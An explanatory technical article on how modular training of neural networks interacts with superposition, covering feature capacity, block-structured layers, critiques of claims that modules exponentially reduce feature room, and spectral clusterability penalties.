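# Training neural networks to be modular, and what it does to superposition

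## Features, superposition and modules

Modular training is a family of methods that push a neural network to divide its neurons into groups, with strong connections inside each group and weak or no connections between groups. Much of the interest in it comes from interpretability. Engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns, and training doesn't produce an explanation of how the finished network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work one out afterwards by studying the network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). If a network came in separate parts, they could study it one part at a time.

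Superposition complicates this plan. Networks tend to represent more properties of their input than they have neurons, by having those properties share neurons. Dividing the neurons into groups does not prevent this, because two properties can share neurons within a group as easily as across a whole layer. Modular training might therefore reduce superposition, only move it, or make the network stop representing some properties.

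### Layers, neurons and features

A neural network works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers are called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and usually passes the result through a nonlinear activation function. The most common activation function in the work discussed here is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights between two layers form a matrix, and training adjusts them to lower a measure of error called the loss. Some lists of activations don't pass through a nonlinear activation function. The main example is the residual stream of a transformer (the architecture behind most language models), a running total to which every layer adds its output.

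The activity of a layer with m neurons is a point in an m-dimensional activation space. The neuron basis describes this point using one axis per neuron. Other axes can describe it equally well, just as a walker can give a position in steps north and east or in steps north-east and north-west.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space. If two features with directions w₁ and w₂ are present with strengths f₁ and f₂, the layer's activity is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found one such direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in both text and pictures. A general definition of a feature is harder to give. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting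 any function of the input, or any concept that people can understand. They provisionally settled on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, a definition they concede is slightly circular.

### How superposition works

A space of m dimensions can hold at most m directions at right angles to each other. If a network represents more than m features in a layer with m dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that reading the layer along one feature's direction also picks up part of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it.

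Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy model where they knew every feature. The input x is a list of n feature values, each of them zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into m < n numbers, h = Wx, and then reconstructs it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and the loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features, two dimensions and few zeros in the data, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. With 80% zeros it kept four features, in two pairs pointing opposite ways. With 90% zeros it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Sparse features rarely occur together, so they rarely interfere with each other, and the ReLU with a negative bias sets small false readings to zero. Without the ReLU, the same network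 does no better by representing more features than it has dimensions.

The trade-off is easiest to see with two features in one dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out this case exactly. Each feature is independently on with probability p and otherwise off. The layer stores the two in opposite directions, as h = f₁ − f₂, and they are read as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and are both read as off. That happens with probability p², so the total expected squared error is 2p². A network that stores one feature perfectly and always reads the other as off has an error of p, so sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without. The best linear readout does far worse than the ReLU here, because it recovers only half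 the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. How much a layer holds in superposition therefore depends partly on how its features are read.

Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. For feature i, it equals ‖wᵢ‖⁴ divided by the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all features j, including i. A feature at right angles to all others has capacity 1, each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, each corner of the pentagon has 2/5, and a dropped feature counts as 0. The capacities in a layer add up to at most its number of dimensions.

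Overlap can also be helpful, so the total overlap in a layer does not measure the harm it does. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur together in stretches of Wikipedia text. Because words are correlated, the model learned overlapping directions for "December" and "Christmas", and the presence of one helped to reconstruct the other. They found this helpful overlap mostly when the layer was very narrow or when training penalised large weights.

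### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, because a layer that represents more features than it has neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, although people often treat them as a sign of it.

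Take two neurons and two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each neuron carries one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45°, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. Yet the directions are still at right angles, each feature still has a whole dimension to itself, and rotating back recovers everything. Shi and colleagues use this example to argue that a definition of superposition should refer to feature directions and leave neurons out of it. They adopt the definition of Prieto and colleagues, under which a set of features is in superposition if every one of them overlaps with another in the set and a single decoder can still recover them all to a stated accuracy. (The definition also admits small sets that overlap although there was room to spare. The stronger claim, that a layer holds more features than dimensions,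 requires a count as well.)

Shi and colleagues describe another way, besides rotation, that a neuron can come to respond to several features. In work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with at least as many neurons as features, random starting weights can put several features on the same neuron, and training can then leave them there. Labels are weak evidence of what a neuron represents in any case. An earlier study by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the inputs that most activate random directions show coherent patterns about as often as the inputs that most activate trained neurons.

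Cleaner-looking neurons after modular training are only weak evidence of reduced superposition. The training may have rotated the features to align with individual neurons without reducing how much they share dimensions.

### Why the neuron basis is sometimes special

In a purely linear space, the choice of coordinates is arbitrary, so individual neurons have no special status. Word embeddings and the residual stream are examples. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the hidden layer of their toy model by any orthogonal matrix O, which replaces W with OW, leaves the output unchanged because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW.

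An elementwise activation function, which acts on each neuron separately, removes the freedom to rotate the basis. For example, if the sums arriving at two neurons are (1, −1), a ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If the sums are first rotated by 45°, they become (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). According to a classical result restated in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), the invertible linear maps that give the same result whether applied before or after the activation function are reorderings of the neurons and, for the ReLU, also positive rescalings of single neurons. Neither changes the set of axes. Elhage and colleagues call a basis that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis.

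An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the activations, has a similar effect through a different mechanism. For an activation vector of length 1, the penalty is 1 if the vector lies along one neuron and 0.71 + 0.71 ≈ 1.41 if it lies at 45° between two. A penalty on the sum of squares would be 1 in both cases, so it would favour no direction.

Experiments support this. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), randomly rotating the activations of a trained network raised its error about as much as leaving the layers up to that point untrained. The activation function seems to determine which directions the network favors. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), an image network with 24 neurons applied its nonlinearity along 48 axes other than the neurons, and its activity lined up with those axes instead.

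Still, a privileged basis only encourages features to align with individual neurons and doesn't guarantee that they will. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model, many neurons became monosemantic on dense data, but more of them became polysemantic as the features grew sparser.

This matters for modules because a module is a set of neurons. Suppose a penalty acts on one weight matrix, with purely linear spaces on both sides. Any matrix factors into a rotation, a diagonal matrix and another rotation (allowing for reflections). If the penalty doesn't apply to the neighbouring matrices, they can absorb the two rotations. This leaves the penalised matrix diagonal, which is as modular as a matrix can be, without changing what the network computes. If there is an elementwise activation function on one side, the neighbouring matrix on that side can't absorb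 its rotation in this way.

### Structural and functional modularity

A module, or block, is a group of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak or no connections to other groups. Structural modularity depends only on the weights. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) explicitly defines it without reference to the data or the activations. Clusterability measures structural modularity. One simple score is the share of squared weight that lies inside modules. Suppose two layers of four neurons are divided into two modules, each containing two neurons from each layer. The matrix between the layers then has eight weights inside modules and eight across them. If all the weights are equal, the score is 0.5. If the eight crossing weights are a tenth the size of the others, the score is 8/8.08, or 0.99. Filan and colleagues use a different score,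 the normalised cut. For each group, they divide the weight that leaves it by the total weight attached to its neurons, then add up the results. A low normalised cut means the network is clusterable.

Functional modularity concerns what the groups do. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) defines it as the presence of components whose functions are somewhat independent and specialised. Researchers usually test for it by ablation, switching off part of a network and seeing which abilities suffer. The strictest form of this test requires a double dissociation, in which removing group A damages one ability but not another, and removing group B does the reverse.

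Modules attracted interpretability researchers, as they do engineers, because each one can be studied separately. Filan and colleagues described inspecting each module and then combining the findings to understand the whole network. Modularity also leaves fewer weights to inspect. Two layers of 1,000 neurons have a million weights between them, but only 100,000 if the neurons are split into ten separate modules of equal size. There was some evidence, too, that groups of neurons are a sensible unit to study. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), tests using ablation and images that excite particular neurons showed that automatic partitions of a network tend to pick out specialised groups, although the tests could not identify any group's task.

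The hope depends on structurally separate modules also having separate functions, but they can fail to do so. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) joined two dense sub-networks with an adjustable number of connections. They found that the sub-networks took on clearly separate functions only when the connections between them were extremely sparse.

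A network can also have separate functions that no grouping of neurons reveals. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and looked for double dissociations between two tasks that need unrelated computations. In networks with the tanh activation function, removing sets of neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.00. Removing subspaces gave 0.37 after a suitable rotation and 0.47 after a more general linear map. The two computations were separable even though they used the same neurons. Saha and colleagues stress that this is a different question from superposition, which concerns how features share dimensions, not whether one computation can be disrupted without the other.

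### Four possible outcomes of modular training

Elhage and colleagues found that a network can give a feature its own dimension, store it in superposition, or drop it. In a modular network, a feature may also stay within one module or spread across several. This gives four outcomes, and a single network may show different ones for different features.

A hypothetical network that sorts documents has a layer of four neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 form module A, and neurons 3 and 4 form module B. Training has removed every weight between the modules in the matrix that leads to the next layer. Four features are common in the data: French, German, computer code and poetry. Legal language and recipes are rarer.

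(a) *Features sit in single modules and on single neurons.* French is on neuron 1, German on neuron 2, code on neuron 3 and poetry on neuron 4. Anyone who studies module A can learn everything the layer represents about French and German, and can read each language from its own neuron. Advocates of modularity would like this outcome. But all four neurons are taken, so a fifth feature would need a fifth neuron.

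(b) *Features sit in single modules but share neurons there.* This is relocated superposition. Module A now holds French on neuron 1, German on neuron 2, and legal language as a moderate response on both, in the direction (0.71, 0.71). Module B holds code, poetry and recipes in the same way. No feature crosses the boundary and the weights look perfectly modular, yet all four neurons are polysemantic. A document in both French and German drives module A to (1, 1), as would a strongly legal document. Each feature can now be confused with fewer others, which may be useful, but the features within a module still overlap.

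(c) *Features stay spread across modules and mix through weights that the training did not penalise.* French excites neurons 1 and 3, and code excites neurons 2 and 4. The penalised matrix has no connections between A and B, but the weights that bring the input into the layer are dense, and so are the weights near the output that add the two halves of each feature back together. French and code share no neurons, but module A alone explains neither of them, and switching it off weakens both. If German excited neurons 1 and 4, it would overlap with both French and code, and the layer would have superposition across the module boundary.

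(d) *Features are dropped.* The four neurons look exactly as they do in (a), with French, German, code and poetry on one neuron each. Legal language and recipes activate none of them. Elhage and colleagues saw this in their toy model, where an L1 penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition, in effect by deleting features below some threshold of importance, and raised the loss. Researchers cannot distinguish this outcome from (a) by inspecting the neurons. They have to know which features the network would otherwise have represented, or test it on documents where those features matter. Such documents are rare, so the average loss may hardly change.

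## How dividing a layer into blocks changes the room for features

Geometry partly determines how far modular training can reduce superposition. A layer with m neurons has m dimensions for its features. Splitting the neurons into blocks restricts which features can share dimensions, but doesn't add any dimensions.

### Capacity adds up to the width

Capacity makes this precise. As a reminder, the capacity of a feature i with direction wᵢ is

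Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, feature i's capacity, Cᵢ, is the share of the variance in a reading along wᵢ that comes from feature i. At a capacity of 2/3, a third of the variance is interference from other features.

The capacities of all n features add up to at most m, which can be shown using the n × n table of overlaps with wᵢ · wⱼ in row i and column j. This table equals WᵀW, and W has only m rows, so the table's rows all lie in a space V of at most m dimensions. If row i is scaled to length 1, the square of its i-th entry is Cᵢ. Because the scaled row lies in V, that entry is at most the length of the projection of the i-th coordinate axis's unit vector onto V, so Cᵢ is at most the square of that length. Over all n axes, these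 squared lengths add up to the dimension of V, which is at most m.

### Efficient layers already contain blocks

Scherlis and colleagues call an arrangement of features efficient if it reaches this limit. They prove that every efficient arrangement is block-semiorthogonal, meaning that the features fall into groups, each with its own subspace perpendicular to the others, and the directions in each group spread evenly over its subspace. Features interfere only within their group. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues often learned such arrangements without any push towards modularity, with features forming opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons in perpendicular subspaces.

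Each of these blocks coincides with a module only if its subspace lines up with a particular set of neurons. It may not, because rotating the whole layer leaves every capacity unchanged. A block of two dimensions can therefore involve all the neurons.

A large block allows more combinations of capacities, while small blocks allow more freedom in the lengths of the directions. Suppose the best capacities for six features in four dimensions are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 4. A single block can provide exactly these. Two blocks of two dimensions can't, because the capacities in each block would have to add up to 2, and no division of the six numbers into two groups achieves that. Within a block, a feature's squared length is proportional to its capacity, so in one large block the capacities fix the ratios between all the lengths, while separate blocks can each have their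 own scale.

Whether training produces small blocks or one large block depends on the model. Elhage and colleagues mostly saw small blocks. Scherlis and colleagues found one large block in their own toy model, where each neuron squares its input and the network has to output a weighted sum of the squared features. Minimising the loss in that model already makes squared length proportional to capacity, so small blocks offer no benefit. Block size matters for interpretability because small blocks allow a choice of axes in which each neuron mixes only a few features, while a large block makes neurons mix many. Scherlis and colleagues therefore suggest that choosing the architecture could help to control how polysemantic a network is.

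### Six features in four neurons

To see what happens when modules impose the small blocks, suppose a layer of four neurons has six independent and equally important features, each with a direction of length 1. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the sum of the squared overlaps over all pairs, counting each pair in both orders and including each feature's overlap with itself, is at least n²/m. It reaches this minimum exactly when the directions are evenly spread. (The sum equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of WᵀW. The eigenvalues add up to n and at most m of them are nonzero, so the sum of their squares is smallest when those m are equal.) Here the minimum is 36/4 = 9. The features' overlaps with themselves account for 6, which leaves 3 as interference.

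In one even arrangement, feature k (for k = 0 to 5) has the direction (½, ±½, 0.71 cos 60k°, 0.71 sin 60k°), with the sign alternating from one feature to the next. Each feature then has an overlap of 0.25 with four of the others and −0.5 with the fifth. The squared overlaps add up to 4 × 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.5, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3.

We now divide the layer into two blocks of two neurons and put three features in each, at 120° to one another: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each feature has an overlap of −0.5 with the two others in its block and none with the three in the other block. The squares of these overlaps again add up to 0.5, so the capacity is again 2/3.

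| | Undivided layer | Two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Total squared overlap | 9 | 9 |
| Capacity of each feature | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Other features it overlaps with | 5 | 2 |
| Average squared overlap with each of those | 0.1 | 0.25 |

Dividing the layer concentrates the same interference in fewer pairs of features, so each feature overlaps with fewer others, but more strongly. Suppose every feature is on 5% of the time. When a given feature is on, at least one feature that overlaps with it is also on in 23% of cases in the undivided layer and 10% of cases in the blocks. The undivided layer could also have used the two triangles, because they are an even arrangement too, so dividing it only rules out other arrangements.

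With a ReLU readout, the triangles are a good choice for rare features. All their overlaps are negative, so when one feature is on, the others receive a negative signal, which the ReLU sets to zero, and the reading is exact. The positive overlaps in the other arrangement produce false readings of 0.25 unless a negative bias suppresses them. But Shi and colleagues point out a weakness of the triangles. If all three features of a triangle are on equally, their directions cancel, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one where all three are off.

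The totals are equal only if the features are independent and equally important, and each lies wholly inside one block and is spread evenly there. Every block also needs the same ratio of features to neurons. With four features in one block and two in the other, the total rises to 16/2 + 4/2 = 10, and the capacities become 1/2 in the crowded block and 1 in the other. If each block keeps only two features, the interference disappears, but the layer represents four features instead of six.

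The same tradeoff occurs in wide layers. When a layer of m neurons holds many more than m features, and the features are well spread out, the typical overlap between two of them is about 1/√m. Dividing a layer of 1,024 neurons into four blocks of 256 therefore raises the typical overlap from 1/32 to 1/16, but each feature overlaps with only a quarter as many others.

Dividing a layer into blocks affects how many features can be on at once. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, studied when a ReLU readout can correctly identify which features are active, if each is either on or off. With m neurons and n features, it can do so for randomly chosen sets of up to the order of m/log n active features. For it to succeed on every possible set, the number of active features has to stay within the order of √m. By the second measure, and ignoring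 constants, the undivided layer of 1,024 neurons can handle any 32 active features, and a block of 256 can handle any 16. Four blocks can together handle 64 if the active features are divided equally among them, but only 16 if they all fall in the same block. The number of active features a divided layer can handle therefore depends heavily on whether modules group features that tend to be on together.

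### Features that occur together

Many features in real data are correlated. Fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same pictures, and so do windows and doors. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on features that came in sets like these. When the models had enough room, they gave correlated features directions at right angles. With less room, they placed the directions close together. With even less, they kept only what the features had in common, storing two features a and b as the single direction (a + b)/√2. The models readily stored features that never occurred together in shared dimensions, and tended to point them in opposite directions.

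In one experiment, models had to fit two correlated sets of three features into three dimensions. They often formed an octahedron in which each pair of opposite corners held one feature from each set. In a larger model with two correlated sets, the features within each set were almost at right angles to each other, even though the layer as a whole was in superposition. This makes sense because an opposite pair fails only when both of its features are on, so a feature is best paired with one that is never on at the same time.

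Modules that group features by their use would do the reverse. Suppose fur and ears always appear together, each with its own random strength between 0 and 1, and windows and doors do the same. No picture contains both an animal and a building. The layer has two neurons. If it is undivided, it can store fur and windows with opposite signs on neuron 1, and ears and doors with opposite signs on neuron 2. A ReLU readout then recovers all four strengths exactly.

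If neuron 1 is instead an animal module and neuron 2 a building module, fur and ears have to share a neuron. If they are stored in opposite directions, they partly cancel in every picture of an animal, and the total squared error averages 1/3. Storing only their average reduces the error to 1/12. It isn't zero because the average doesn't determine which of the two was stronger. All four features have a capacity of 1/2 in each of these arrangements, even though the errors differ, because capacity depends only on the features' directions.

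The example suggests that sharing could cause more error in modules built around features used together. The same would hold for experts chosen per input if each expert holds the features of one kind of input. This is an extrapolation from toy models, and the added error may be smaller in practice. A module with enough neurons can keep its correlated features at right angles, and Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between correlated features can help. In the example, too, storing the average of the two features loses much less than treating them as opposites.

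### Do blocks leave exponentially less room?

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) say in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* that dividing a layer into blocks greatly reduces the room for features. They trained networks with a penalty that encourages clusterable weights, and gave a theoretical argument for why this should make features easier to find.

Golechha and colleagues start from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For any N points in a high-dimensional space, the lemma guarantees a linear map into m dimensions that changes the squared distances between them by at most a fraction ε, if m is greater than 8 ln(N)/ε². So m dimensions can hold roughly e^(ε²m/8) nearly orthogonal directions, which Golechha and colleagues write as e^m, leaving out the constant. They argue that dividing the layer into blocks of m₁, …, mₖ neurons reduces this number from e^(m₁ + … + mₖ)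 to e^(m₁) + … + e^(mₖ). They conclude that modularity exponentially reduces the search space for sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a long list of directions and describe each activation vector as a sum of a few of them.

With the constant restored and ε = 0.5, dividing a layer of 1,024 neurons into four blocks would reduce the number of directions from about 79 trillion to about 12,000.

But the lemma only gives a lower bound on how many directions fit. With ε = 0.1, the same formula gives 3.6 directions for the undivided layer and 5.5 for the four blocks together. Both numbers are far too low, since either layer can fit 1,024 directions at exact right angles. A bound this loose can't show that one layer has less room than another.

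Dividing a layer into blocks lowers the limit on how many feature directions can fit. A simple volume argument shows that at most 3^m directions fit in m dimensions if no two overlap by more than 0.5. For a block of 256 neurons, this limit is still more than 10¹²², so it has no practical effect. The limit also doesn't account for whether the features can be recovered. Shi and colleagues note that recovering them from a sum of several directions may be impossible even when every pair of directions is well separated.

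The argument also depends on every feature staying within one block, which a block-diagonal weight matrix doesn't enforce. Suppose the matrix has two invertible blocks, A and B. A direction with a part u in the first group of neurons and a part v in the second becomes Au in the first group and Bv in the second, so a direction spread across both groups stays spread across both. The matrix has full rank, so its output can point in any direction in the m-dimensional space, and no room is lost. In the extreme case of the identity matrix, every neuron is its own block, and every direction passes through unchanged.

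Features stay inside blocks only if something besides dividing the layer keeps them there, such as dividing the neighbouring matrices into blocks too. If they do, researchers could train a separate sparse autoencoder on each block. A list of N directions in m dimensions contains mN numbers. Splitting it among four equal blocks gives four lists, each with N/4 directions in m/4 dimensions, for a total of mN/4 numbers. This fourfold saving is useful but not exponential.

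Golechha and colleagues make a similar argument about the regions, called polytopes, into which a ReLU network divides its input space. Within each region the same neurons are on, and the network is linear. A layer of m neurons has at most 2^m on/off patterns, and they claim that dividing the layer into k blocks of m₁, …, mₖ neurons changes this maximum to the sum 2^(m₁) + … + 2^(mₖ). But when the blocks receive separate inputs, any pattern in one block can occur with any pattern in another, so the numbers of patterns in each block should be multiplied, not added.

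Blocks can still reduce the number of regions, though by much less. Six neurons that receive four inputs can divide the input space into 57 regions if their weights are dense. If they are split into two blocks, each with three neurons and two inputs, each block can divide its own plane into 7 regions. Together the blocks can then produce 49 regions, whereas the sum formula would give 16.

### Why less superposition should raise the loss

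Dividing a layer into blocks need not harm performance if it only moves interference around. Reducing superposition is more likely to harm performance, because when a network shares dimensions between features, this usually lowers its loss.

The squaring model of Scherlis and colleagues gives exact figures for the six features in four dimensions. Its expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

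Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The kurtosis κ is the average fourth power of a feature's value when the values have mean 0 and variance 1, and it is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. The first term grows when the network represents features too weakly, and the second measures interference. The second term depends only on the total squared overlap, so the two triangles and the evenly spread arrangement have exactly the same loss.

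Suppose six features each have importance 1 and are on 5% of the time, with values spread uniformly around zero, which gives a kurtosis of 36. If the lengths of their directions are chosen to minimise the loss, storing all six produces a loss of 5.8, while giving four of them a dimension each and dropping the other two produces a loss of 70. If the features are always on, their kurtosis is 1.8 and dropping two is better, with a loss of 1.6 compared with 2.7 for storing all six. The two strategies have equal loss at a kurtosis of 3, which these features reach when they are on 60% of the time.

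*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) extends this to many features of unequal frequency. Liu and colleagues trained a variant of Elhage and colleagues' toy model and controlled superposition through weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. With positive weight decay, the network stored roughly as many features as it had dimensions (m) and dropped the rest, and the loss closely followed the total frequency of the dropped features. When they reversed the weight decay to push every direction towards length 1, the network stored all the features with overlaps. The loss was lower at the same width, and over a wide range of feature frequencies it fell in proportion to 1/m, as squared overlaps do.

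Widening a layer can reduce loss much more with strong superposition than without superposition. Suppose there are 1,000 features, and each feature's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. A layer with 50 dimensions and no superposition can represent the 50 most common features, and misses 40% of all feature occurrences. Doubling the width reduces this only to 31%. With strong superposition, doubling the width halves the loss.

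Liu and colleagues examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature. In the matrix that produces the models' output, the squared overlaps between tokens fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the −1 that the toy model predicts. Liu and colleagues conclude that training should encourage superposition, while many interpretability researchers want the opposite.

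If each feature stays in one of k equal blocks, its typical squared overlap with another feature in the block is k times as large, but only 1/k as many features overlap with it, so the expected interference is unchanged, at least for independent features. A method that reduces superposition in a crowded layer should raise the loss. If modular training doesn't change the loss, it more likely moved the superposition or never affected it. The exception is a layer with spare neurons, where features may share neurons only because of their random starting weights, and separating them could leave the loss unchanged.

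The evidence from language models is indirect, however. Shi and colleagues point out that it covers only the output matrix, not the intermediate layers, which include the hidden layers that Golechha and colleagues made modular. It also compares models of different widths, and only the toy experiments vary the amount of superposition at a fixed width.

### Computing with shared neurons

Hidden layers also compute new features from the ones they receive, and dividing a layer into blocks does reduce the room for this. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports that Adler and Shavit (2024) found an exponential gap between the number of features a layer can store and the number of computations a network of the same size can perform. According to the paper, this puts networks under strong pressure to compress their computations into as few neurons as possible.

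According to Shi and colleagues, a layer of width m can store a number of sparse on-off features that grows exponentially with m. They also give a limit on how many ANDs a network can compute, where each AND detects that two particular features are both on. If a network with a fixed number of m × m layers and a fixed precision for each weight must be able to compute any ordered list of d′ ANDs, given suitable weights, then d′ can be at most of the order of m²/log m.

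This limit comes from counting weights, and a matrix with k equal blocks has only m²/k of them, so dividing every layer into four blocks reduces the limit to about a quarter. The limit applies to networks that must be able to compute every list of this kind, and a particular list may need far fewer weights. Blocks also restrict which features can be combined, because a neuron can compute an AND only if it receives both features. Two features confined to different blocks can't be combined until a later layer connects the blocks.

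It is less clear whether trained networks share neurons in order to compute more. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. It achieved a lower loss than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) disputed this because the network's fixed embedding had slightly mixed the features in the target output, and the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

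*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) studied the task again without the mixing. The network handled only half of the features when trained on squared error. It handled all 100 when trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily. Each feature then used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. How much worse a network does without sharing neurons therefore depends on the loss function as well as the width. Forbidding sharing would not have hurt the network trained on squared error, because it didn't share neurons anyway.

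Average error is also a poor guide to what a layer still computes. In an extreme case, *The Ball and the Box* (2026) describes a layer that fails on most inputs even though the expected share of wrong operations is below 10⁻²¹. A modular network could likewise match the original network's average loss but fail at computations the original performed correctly.

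## Penalties that reward clusterable weights

The most direct way to make a network modular is to score how modular its weights are and include that score in the loss. (Penalties on connection length produce modules only indirectly.) Of the two best-known penalties of this kind, the one by Filan and colleagues derives the groups from the weights, while the one by Golechha and colleagues uses groups fixed before training starts.

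### The network as a weighted graph

Filan and colleagues treat a network as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each neuron is a point, including the input pixels and the outputs. Lines join neurons in adjacent layers, and each line's weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between the two neurons. The graph leaves out biases. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, each point is a whole channel.

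As a formula, the normalised cut for groups X₁, …, Xₖ is

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the weight that leaves group i, and vol(Xᵢ) adds up the line weights at each of its neurons. The cut divided by k is a probability. Pick a group at random, then pick one of the line ends attached to its neurons, with heavier lines more likely. The probability that this line leads out of the group is n-cut/k. Filan and colleagues normally use 12 groups, so a cut of 12 means that every line leaves its group, and a cut of 6 means that about half of the weight does.

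Finding the grouping with the lowest cut is intractable for large graphs, so spectral clustering is used to approximate it. Let A be the table of line weights and D the diagonal matrix of each neuron's total line weight. The normalised Laplacian is D⁻¹(D − A). The algorithm finds the k eigenvectors of the Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues and uses each neuron's k entries in them as its coordinates. It then groups neurons whose coordinates are close together.

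A graph with two layers of two neurons shows why this works. Each neuron connects to its partner in the other layer with weight 1 and to the partner's neighbour with weight ε. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The second is 2ε/(1 + ε), and its eigenvector is +1 on one pair of partners and −1 on the other, which separates the pairs. The normalised cut between the pairs is also 2ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1 both are 0.18. With ε = 1 both are 1, and the pairs are no longer distinct groups. In larger graphs the eigenvalues and the cut aren't equal, but bounds connect them, so if the k-th eigenvalue is small, a good division into k groups exists.

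A low cut can result from the sizes of the weights alone. If most weights are close to zero and a few are large, even a random arrangement of them is easy to cut. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the entries of each weight matrix 50 times and compare the trained network with its shuffled copies. If the trained network is more clusterable than the copies, some of its clusterability comes from how training arranged the weights.

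By this test, ordinary training already produces some structure. Networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST handwritten digits, had an average cut of 10.02, against 10.17 for their shuffles. After pruning, which removed 90% of the weights, the figures were 8.88 and 9.18. With both pruning and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, they were 8.35 and 9.25. Every network had a lower cut than all 50 of its shuffles. But even at a cut of 8.35, about 70% of the weight leaves its group. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a forerunner of this work, describes its pruned networks as still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

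The structure seems to come from learning. Networks that failed to learn random labels were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies, while networks that memorised a smaller set of random labels were more clusterable than theirs. Training on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines produced cuts between those from training on either alone. Filan and colleagues had expected the mixture to produce lower cuts than either, because they guessed that different regions of a network process different kinds of input.

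### A penalty on the eigenvalues

Filan and colleagues penalised the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of the Laplacian because small eigenvalues guarantee a good division. The derivative of an eigenvalue with respect to the (symmetrised) Laplacian is the eigenvector multiplied by its own transpose, so gradient descent can lower the eigenvalues directly. The penalty weakens lines between neurons with very different coordinates and strengthens lines between neurons with similar coordinates. Nobody has to choose the groups in advance, and they can change during training.

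Computing eigenvalues was slow, partly because of a coding problem that the team noticed too late, so they tested the penalty only on small networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, using MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. They trained ten networks in each condition.

| Penalty | Pruning | Cut | Cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
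| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 0.957 |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 0.959 |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 0.934 |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 0.896 |

Without pruning, the penalty lowered the cut without reducing accuracy. But the cut of the shuffled copies fell further, to 8.14, so a random arrangement of the same weights was easier to divide than the trained one. The penalty had mainly changed the sizes of the weights. Only the pruned networks became more clusterable in relative terms, although Filan and colleagues write that the penalised networks did so in general.

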